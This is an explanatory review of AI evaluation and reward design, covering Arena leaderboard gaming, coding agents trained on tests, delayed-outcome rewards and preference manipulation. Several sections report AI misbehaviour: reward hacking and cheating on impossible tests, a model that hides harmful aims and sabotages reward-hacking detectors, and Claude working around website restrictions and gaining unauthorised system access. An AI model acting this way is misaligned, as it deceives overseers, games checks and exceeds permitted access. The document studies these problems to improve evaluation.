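where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model 64%. Apart from the scale, this is the formula that developers use to train reward models on raters' choices. A company that optimises for Arena is therefore optimising for much the same thing as in RLHF, namely which of two answers someone prefers on first reading.

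The rating formula assumes that the published results are an unbiased sample. Singh and colleagues argued that companies broke this assumption by publishing only the best of their privately tested variants. They named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In their simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the rating by about 100 points.

Arena replied that this figure depended on how much the simulated variants' scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and fell towards zero as new votes arrived. It said any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. Cohere, where some of the critics work, had itself tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

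The two figures differ so much because they reflect very different amounts of variation in the variants' scores. The best of ten typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. A gain of 11 from the best of 50 implies a standard deviation of only about 5, which is roughly what chance alone would produce if each variant received 3,000 votes. If the variants are in fact equally good, Arena is right that the advantage is small and temporary.

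If voters really do like one variant more than the others, its advantage will persist in new votes. Arena regards this as a benefit because private testing "helps providers identify their best models". That is true if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality. Otherwise, private testing helps a company find the variant that voters like most, even though they will never have to rely on its answers.

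Arena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to state explicitly that every company may test multiple variants. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues think the method is worth saving, and say that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if done properly.

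### Llama 4 and the appeal of style

Llama 4 is the clearest public example of a model tuned for votes. In April 2025 Meta announced Maverick, an openly available Llama 4 model, with an Arena rating of 1,417, which put it in second place. The rating came from an experimental, unreleased version that Meta had optimised for conversation and that wrote long, enthusiastic answers with plenty of emoji. When Arena later rated the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the high-scoring model had been customised for human preference.

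Luck in choosing among the 27 variants Meta tested privately can't explain all of the difference between the versions. Tuning for conversation evidently won votes. The episode doesn't show that the experimental version was less accurate, or how much of its advantage came from length, friendliness or better explanations. But early versions of GPT-4o also impressed Arena's voters while improving little on OpenAI's internal tests, so votes and ability can diverge.

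Arena's researchers tried to separate these influences in 2024 by adding the length and formatting of each answer to the rating formula. Length had a far larger effect than headings, bold type or lists. After the adjustment, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and models with a plainer style rose. But longer answers often contain more useful detail, so adjusting for length can also remove credit that a model deserves.

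Style can affect scores even when a test has an answer key, because another language model often does the marking. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), AI judges tend to favour longer answers even when they contain errors. Kalai and colleagues note that this happens even in mathematics, where a judge has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. Some evaluators, such as Artificial Analysis, correct for this by adjusting scores for length, as it does on a test of health advice. On a test of office work, it deliberately rewards style by having AI judges compare how professionally the documents are presented.

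### Errors that disappear in the average

A single average score gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose model A makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 questions, all trivial. Model B makes 60, of which 55 are trivial and five are each 100 times as harmful as a trivial one. B has the higher accuracy, 94% to 92%. But if a trivial mistake counts as one unit of harm, A's mistakes add up to 80 units and B's to 555.

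A penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve this, because it is usually the same for every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a lift's capacity is more dangerous than inventing an acronym's meaning, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the use, but they chose a uniform one because people can agree on it.

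Rare errors may not appear in a test. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one question in 10,000, a benchmark the size of SimpleQA has about a 65% chance of containing no example of it. A service that used the model to answer a billion questions a day would make that mistake 100,000 times every day.

Some newer tests give serious errors more weight. On a test of business software, Artificial Analysis gives an agent zero for a task if it breaks any condition it was supposed to leave intact. On a test of legal work, a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. These rules are much stricter than averaging scores across separate facts, but zero is still the lowest possible mark, so a disastrous attempt scores no lower than leaving the task undone.

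The later effects of a model's work are harder to include in a test. The company's test of office work simulates projects lasting several weeks, in which later tasks build on earlier ones. But the model does each task in a separate run, and for later weeks it may receive standard reference files instead of its own earlier work. Using these files keeps the comparison fair, since one early mistake can't ruin the later tasks. It also means that a model that leaves a confusing spreadsheet in week one might not have to use it in week three.

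### What would be lost without benchmarks

A benchmark revealed o4-mini's error rate. Without a shared set of questions, OpenAI could have described the model as knowledgeable, and nobody could easily have compared it with a more cautious one. Researchers then used the same test to show that the headline number was misleading. Similarly, OpenAI's checks on the flattering GPT-4o update were missing a test for sycophancy.

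A narrow test can be enough to correct a fault that is easy to recognise, if fixing it doesn't lower other scores. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that begins too many answers with "Certainly". Guessing is harder to remove because a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other benchmark.

A high score doesn't always mean that a model was trained on the test questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its AA-Omniscience questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, scores on those should have been noticeably higher than on the private ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* found suspicious gains in many models on other benchmarks, but it concludes only that scores need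 auditing.

Reiter would go further and measure what AI does for the people who use it, for example by running experiments on whether it makes programmers more productive. Such experiments are slow, expensive and still rare. A benchmark can compare dozens of models in the week they come out, so it is more useful to a company choosing its next release, even if it doesn't measure what happens to the work afterwards.

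## Do coding agents trained to pass tests neglect what happens afterwards?

A coding agent rewarded by automated tests can't raise its score through flattery, so sycophancy can't explain any problems this training causes. If training on immediate scores generally makes systems insensitive to later effects, we would expect coding agents to write code that passes its tests but causes problems later.

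### How a passed test becomes a reward

A training task usually gives the agent a repository (the files that make up a program) and a description of a bug or missing feature. The agent reads and edits the files and runs commands until it considers the work finished. Software then runs the tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its two kinds of test. Some fail on the original program and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass before and after the fix, and check that it hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and succeeds only if all of them pass.

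A developer can turn this arrangement into a reward signal by giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a common version, the model attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares each reward with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful attempts. Both earn the same reward, even if one is a tidy three-line correction and the other is 200 lines of tangled special cases.

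Training agents to pass tests doesn't necessarily make their code worse. The reward favours tangled code only where it passes tests more often than tidy code, perhaps because adding a special case is less risky than reorganising a function. Developers can also combine tests with other rewards, such as a rubric for style.

### What a passed test leaves out

Suppose an online shop's program calculates sales tax in three places, and an agent has to add a new kind of order. It could copy the calculation a fourth time and pass every test. If the tax rate later changes and a programmer updates only three of the copies, the shop will charge some customers the wrong amount.

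Security faults can be just as hard to detect. A login page that stores passwords in plain text still admits the right people and turns away the wrong ones, which is all that an ordinary login test checks. But if someone steals the password file, they can read every password in it. Confusing names and needlessly long functions don't change test results either, but they make the code slower for the next programmer to understand.

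An experienced reviewer can often find these faults immediately, and most of the research relies on such reviewers.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project review proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the program. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

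The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure to adjust for inconsistency between reviewers, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On the adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than their test score. The reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

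Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases the change passed every test but broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. The 24-point gap therefore includes ordinary bugs that the tests missed, as well as code that would have been hard to maintain.

Two models with nearly the same test score can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

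The study may make the agents look worse than they would be in practice. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The gap seemed to widen by about ten points a year, but the trend wasn't statistically significant when METR included only the best model of each period. The study also didn't compare models trained in different ways, so it can't show that test-based rewards caused the poor code.

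An earlier METR comparison used 18 much larger tasks, for which the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR staff judged none of its solutions ready to merge. This suggests the gap may be larger for bigger changes, though one model and 18 tasks are weak evidence.

METR also ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. Their mistake is still relevant, because a company that had asked these developers to rate the tools would have received praise for tools that slowed them down.

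### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

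OpenAI also found that its own models and those of Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, so the models must have seen these in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which the research organisation Epoch AI now labels "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

METR's maintainers found bad code that had passed its tests, but OpenAI mainly found the opposite problem, with tests rejecting good code. A model trained on tasks with the fault OpenAI found would get no reward for a sound solution and would be rewarded for guessing or remembering an arbitrary name. The developer might then blame the model for neglecting quality, even though the reward had never favoured quality.

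OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers said the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put this figure at 4.1%.

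The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. The score doesn't show whether the model passed them by submitting an incomplete solution, correctly inferring an unstated requirement or having seen the answer before.

### Marking code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tries to measure what maintainers care about. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, the maintainer listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets, including less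 serious ones such as readability.

Ordinary tests check whether the program works. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how much code it may add, and a language model reviews the code's quality. The agent's own tests must fail on the original program, since a test that passes there wouldn't have detected the problem.

In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change, so the benchmark penalised the agent for a problem that had not yet appeared.

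Opus 4.8 had the best results when the benchmark came out in June 2026. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The 13.4% figure is widely quoted, but it covers only the hardest third of the tasks. The scores imply that Opus 4.8 got roughly 87% on the easiest 50.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on more projects, requires larger changes and has 43% more criteria that can block a merge. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the program, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

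That score is a lower limit on the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A blocked solution scores zero and no solution can score more than 100%, so Fable 5.2 must have avoided every blocking fault in at least 49% of its attempts. The true share could be considerably higher if its accepted solutions lost marks for minor faults.

Cognition writes that models still struggle to "anticipate long-term consequences of their changes". It sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents, but its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9% on the new benchmark, down from 50.0% on the previous version. Independent evidence about the benchmark is limited. Epoch AI labels the previous version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

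FrontierCode may also be stricter than real projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged. While checking one task, an AI agent found a security flaw in the project's own version, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Human programmers and reviewers overlook later consequences too, so an imperfect score doesn't show that a model's training is at fault.

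### Making agents extend their own code

A maintainer's opinion is only a prediction of how hard the next change will be. A benchmark can measure that difficulty more directly by having the agent make the next change itself. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) has an agent write a program and then extend its own code to meet successive new requirements.

In most runs, the code became more repetitive from one round to the next, and more of its complexity accumulated in a few large functions. Asking for cleaner code improved the agents' first versions but didn't stop the decline.

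This comes closer to measuring a delayed outcome than a single review can, because a poor early decision can make a later requirement harder to meet. But it doesn't isolate the effect of training on tests, since a model without that training might write code that is worse in the first round and deteriorates faster. The agents also make every decision alone, whereas in practice a programmer might notice the code getting messy and ask them to reorganise it.

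### How often do models game the tests?

Neglecting quality is different from reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests without doing the work they were meant to check. Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of attempts on a broad set of software tasks and in 30.4% of attempts on a small set of AI research tasks. The model could see the full scoring procedure in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

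The highest rate of cheating comes from tasks that can't be completed honestly. Reiter describes a study by Zhong and colleagues in which the tests contradicted the instructions or each other, for instance by requiring a function to give two different answers to the same input. Any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, the most of any model in the study.

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so that figure doesn't mean GPT-5 cheated on three quarters of its ordinary work. But real tests sometimes contain mistakes, and the useful response is to tell the user. Reiter points out that no developer he has worked with would bypass tests this way, because developers use tests to produce good software. A reward for passing tests doesn't measure whether the software is good.

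Developers can reduce the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks where models were especially prone to them. This was the company's own measurement, and models that use shortcuts 65% less often may still use them frequently. Still, the drop suggests that reward hacking depends on how a company trains its models and isn't an inevitable result of using tests.

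### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether reward hacking affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Claude's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

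The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it started doing worse on all their tests of other misconduct, such as deception and cooperation with fictional criminals, though nobody had trained it to do these things.

When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a reassuring answer. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to cheat.

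Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training prompts, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A company that tested the model only in conversation could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Changing the instructions worked better. During reinforcement learning, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still learned to cheat in nearly all of them, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. They think a model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens the whole pattern, while giving permission to cheat weakens the association.

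This is strong evidence of cause and effect in the models tested, because the researchers controlled the training and measured what changed. It is weaker evidence about commercial systems, because the researchers taught the models how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating would work. They also said that normal safety tests would easily detect the resulting misconduct.

The experiment also suggests that reward alone doesn't determine how a model turns out. Two models earned the same reward by cheating on the same tasks, yet behaved very differently elsewhere because their instructions during training had been different. Attempting to sabotage a detector is also closer to a conjecture by Wang and Huang than to insensitivity to later effects. They extend their multitask model to suggest that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to damaging it.

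### Claude's workarounds

Some recent incidents look like what test-based rewards would encourage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. It submitted a sensitive form, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed restricted data on a website. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

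Training that rewards only completed tasks could produce this behaviour. An agent that stops at a restriction and reports it gets no reward, so trying even an unlikely workaround has a higher expected reward. Similarly, on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

But these cases don't establish that training to pass tests was the cause. The instructions may have emphasised finishing the task, or Claude may not have recognised the restriction as a prohibition. It may also have learned to work around obstacles from the many texts that describe how programmers get past broken links and faulty tools. Separating these explanations would require comparing models trained with and without a reward for stopping.

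In more serious incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed these incidents partly to the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also said that a configuration mistake, which had given the models access to the internet, was a cause of three of the incidents.

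The company then paused some of its reinforcement learning. Most of it had resumed by the start of September, but some high-risk training tasks stayed on hold until staff reviewed them or improved the monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause shows that Anthropic considered its training tasks risky, but not that it thought their rewards had caused the incidents, since an agent could also do damage during training itself.

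### Large projects and better code

Coding agents now do work that would be hard to explain if they ignored everything beyond the next test. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do the work by hand.

This is a customer's account in a product announcement, and it doesn't cover how the code fared over the following months. Migrations are also well suited to tests, because the program should usually do the same things afterwards as before. But a change that large still has to fit with a lot of existing code. Migrations are also a form of maintenance, so an agent that can do one in a day reduces the work left by earlier programming decisions.

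The quality of agents' code has also improved. In METR's study, most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, up from 13.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference between its two scores doesn't measure neglect, because FrontierCode's tasks are different and much harder.

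Fable 5 came out within days of FrontierCode, too soon for Anthropic to have trained it in response to the published results, so the timing doesn't support the idea that its code improved because evaluators began to measure quality. Anthropic may already have been rewarding quality privately, or more capable models may write better code. Either explanation would count against the idea that developers' reliance on tests must lead agents to neglect maintainability.

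How much maintainability will matter depends partly on who maintains the code. METR notes that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. Duplicated code is hard for people to maintain because they forget where the copies are, but an agent can search millions of lines in seconds. That makes duplication easier to manage only if the agent does the search, and Cognition had to add explicit criteria for things such as fixing every instance of a bug.

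## Can later consequences be made part of the reward?

Developers can train a model on people's predictions of later consequences, as when a maintainer rejects duplicated code because they expect it to cause problems. They can also simulate the consequences of an answer, or wait and measure them. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly with simulated people or with outcomes that are easy to check.

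### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be happy with the purchase and gives a high rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated the advice, which they call hindsight simulation.

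Their main experiment was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and bought one product or nothing after the conversation. A language model simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television didn't have 8K. The customer compared two such experiences only after seeing how they turned out, and chose the better one. The researchers trained the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF. Another language model played the customer, so no real person took part in the training.

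The researchers scored each purchase at −1 if the product failed the requirement. If it met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. A small Llama model trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71, even though its simulated customers gave it nearly the highest possible ratings. The same model trained with hindsight averaged 0.18.

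Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person used one of the chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and the buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
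| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

This is strong evidence about a narrow problem. The chatbot had the correct product details in front of it, so a reward for factual accuracy might have prevented the false claims just as well. Hindsight simulation would be more valuable for questions with no known correct answer, such as whether to leave a job, but then the simulator has to predict how someone's life would turn out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex, multi-stage consequences.

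They argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because it isn't shown the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't earn reward by misleading it. When they used the small Llama model as its own simulator, the average purchase score was still positive, at 0.12. But a simulator's mistakes can do harm. If it overestimates how often new restaurants succeed, the chatbot will learn to encourage people to open them.

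### Training tutors on a later test

Teaching has a natural delayed outcome, which is whether the student can solve the next problem alone. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used it to train AI tutors. The tutor discussed a mathematics problem with a simulated student, a small language model that made genuine mistakes. The student then attempted a different version of the problem 16 times, with the tutor's side of the conversation hidden. If the student's success rate rose, the basic reward was

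(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A student who went from 40% to 70% would earn the tutor a reward of 0.5, half the possible improvement. Telling the student the answer no longer helped, because the student was tested on a new problem and couldn't see what the tutor had said.

When the researchers used only this reward, the tutor still gave away solutions in 61% of conversations, with the same gain in the student's score. Giving away solutions no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The researchers had to add a penalty for tutors that gave away the solution or said something false.

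The trained tutors asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although this was not part of the reward. They also largely stopped reducing their help over time, for instance by setting independent work. Reducing help benefits students over many problems, but the reward covered only one. Extending the reward's horizon to the next test had made the tutors better at preparing students for that test, but worse at a practice that helps students later.

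Macina and colleagues didn't test whether real students learned more. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that such evidence is scarce. Many evaluations measured teaching style, but far fewer measured human learning, and fewer still measured what students remembered later.

One large trial measured learning months later. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Taipei high-school students through a five-month programming course. Every student had the same chatbot. For half the students, an algorithm estimated how much they knew, partly from their conversations with the chatbot, and chose the next exercise to improve their future performance. The others worked through a fixed sequence. The students whose exercises were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations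 higher on a final exam taken without AI help.

The algorithm maximised predicted learning rather than the exam result itself, and the researchers didn't retrain the chatbot. Still, the trial shows that a system can plan for a later benefit and deliver it to real people. Engagement also rose, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the increase produced much of the gain, so engagement and benefit evidently don't always conflict.

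### Predicting long-term value from early signs

Recommender companies often estimate a long-term effect from an early measure called a surrogate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked this method on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect of each tested change over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

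Of the changes predicted to help, 79% had a clear benefit over 63 days, and none proved clearly harmful. The prediction missed 35% of the changes that had a clear benefit. The researchers report that the predictions matched the 63-day results about 95% of the time. That looks slightly too high, because 86.5% of the predictions and 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive, which allows at most 92.5% agreement. Much of the agreement came from changes for which both were inconclusive.

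Two-week tests let Netflix try about four times as many ideas, so it could accept missing some improvements. The company later adopted a surrogate built from its past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix had used the surrogate in 257 tests.

Surrogates are less reliable when companies learn them by observing users without running experiments. People with more free time watch more this week and are more likely to keep subscribing, but getting a busy person to watch more may not make them more likely to stay. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which observational methods often misjudged the long-term effect of advertising and sometimes got its direction wrong.

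An early measure can rise while the outcome it is meant to predict falls. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives the example of a change that appeals to loyal subscribers but annoys those close to leaving. If 900 loyal subscribers each watch ten minutes more and 100 wavering subscribers each watch five minutes less, average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes. The loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, so the company loses subscribers even though average viewing has risen.

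Spotify went further and built a long-term prediction into its podcast recommendations. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. So their system estimates both how a user will respond to a recommendation now and how much that response will strengthen a lasting habit of listening to the show. In one A/B test, the system increased affected users' listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days.

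Maystre and colleagues compare measuring how one recommendation affects months of app use to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They made credit assignment manageable by looking only at later listening to the recommended show. The effects of a chatbot's advice can rarely be tracked this way, because people don't return every week to the same suggestion about a difficult sister as they might to a show.

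Rewarding results over a longer period doesn't make the target worthwhile either. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses predictions of what a user will do after opening an item as a stand-in for whether they will return. The reward is zero if the user never enters what the paper calls the "rabbit hole".

*Impatient Bandits* (2023) explains that a surrogate works only if it captures everything about a change that affects the later outcome. Chatbot training could easily break this condition. Suppose satisfied users have usually made good decisions because good advice caused both the satisfaction and the decisions. If training then raises satisfaction through flattery, a surrogate based on satisfaction will wrongly predict better decisions.

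### Asking people again later

A more direct method is to ask people what they think of an answer after they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this. If someone asks a chatbot about a holiday, for example, the extension asks them to rate the conversation straight away. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether they would now rate it differently. Browsing records stay on the user's computer unless the user agrees to share them.

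In a two-week trial with eight people, the extension collected follow-up ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. The clearest change was in trust, which usually fell, often after people had checked the answer against other sources. The trial shows that the method is workable, but it had too few participants to show much about how often people change their minds. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings.

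Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode in which developers would use information of this kind. Users would choose the mode and could ask the assistant to act as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. Days or weeks later, users who agreed would answer questions about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and train on them only after validating them.

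The proposal also includes signals that take fewer resources to collect. A grader could check each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Developers could also train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out. Comparing whole conversations by their eventual results would take the most resources. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is just busy. Each reassuring reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them could delay an honest look at the relationship, and graders who rate one reply at a time would miss this.

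This position paper proposes the mode but doesn't implement it. Regret is also an imperfect measure, because people must recognise a mistake to regret it, and most of the Claude users who had apparently acted on a false belief showed no sign of recognising their mistake.

### How many people would it take?

Chance alone makes the averages of two groups differ, so a trial has to be large enough to tell a real effect from luck. With *n* people in each group, the typical chance difference is about √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect needs to be about 2.8 times as large. Rearranging this gives

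people per group ≈ 16/*d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect | *d* | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Second ratings in the shop experiment | 0.79 | 26 |
| A strong immediate preference | 0.5 | 64 |
| Exam scores in Taipei | 0.15 | 711 |
| A small delayed benefit | 0.05 | 6,400 |

Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, although adjusting for students' earlier results can reduce the number needed. The Taipei trial had only about 385 students per group, so its estimate is less certain than its size might suggest.

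Real trials of a chatbot update would often need more people than the table shows. If a fifth of users answered the follow-up survey, a company would need to contact 32,000 per group to hear from 6,400, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't. If the update changed only one conversation in ten, an effect of 0.05 in those conversations would average 0.005 overall, and detecting it would take 640,000 people per group. Random assignment stops other causes, such as a divorce or a new job, from systematically favouring either version. But these causes still make people's outcomes vary more, which is one reason *d* is so small.

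A company with a billion users could find enough people for a six-month trial. The harder problem is that a trial of two versions produces one comparison, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a huge number of answers. Delayed measurements are therefore better for choosing between finished models, or for checking whether a quick proxy predicts anything useful, than as the reward itself.

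### Checks that can block a release

A company can also refuse to release a model that fails a particular test, even if it does well on other metrics. OpenAI promised to do this after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Han and colleagues recommend separate checks because their model for predicting heart reactions, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone. Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update.

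Rejecting any model that fails a flattery test has an advantage over adding a flattery penalty to the reward. A large enough gain in approval can outweigh the penalty, but a model that fails the test is rejected however well it scores on everything else.

The check still has to use something measurable before release, such as how often the model endorses harmful plans, so it can't directly detect an effect that takes a year to appear. The check also becomes less reliable if a team can keep trying. If a test wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time, and a team submits ten bad models whose results are independent, at least one has a 65% chance of passing. Limiting the number of attempts, or running a new test on any model that passes, would reduce this risk.

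### A reason to change what people want

Even if a company could measure how satisfied every user was a year later, training on the result could reward the system for changing users' preferences instead of serving them, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified if she had known this at the start.

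The length of the horizon can determine whether a system benefits from such influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob gives the first piece of conspiracy content a reward of −100, but it changes his views and he gives each later piece +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him this content brings a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. The system therefore has a reason to influence Bob only if it counts three or more steps.

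Carroll and colleagues prove that if a system can permanently change someone's preferences, and the person's average ratings would be higher after the change, then over a long enough horizon the system receives more reward by causing it. For example, if the change takes away 100 points of satisfaction at first and then adds one point a day, the gains make up for the loss after 100 days.

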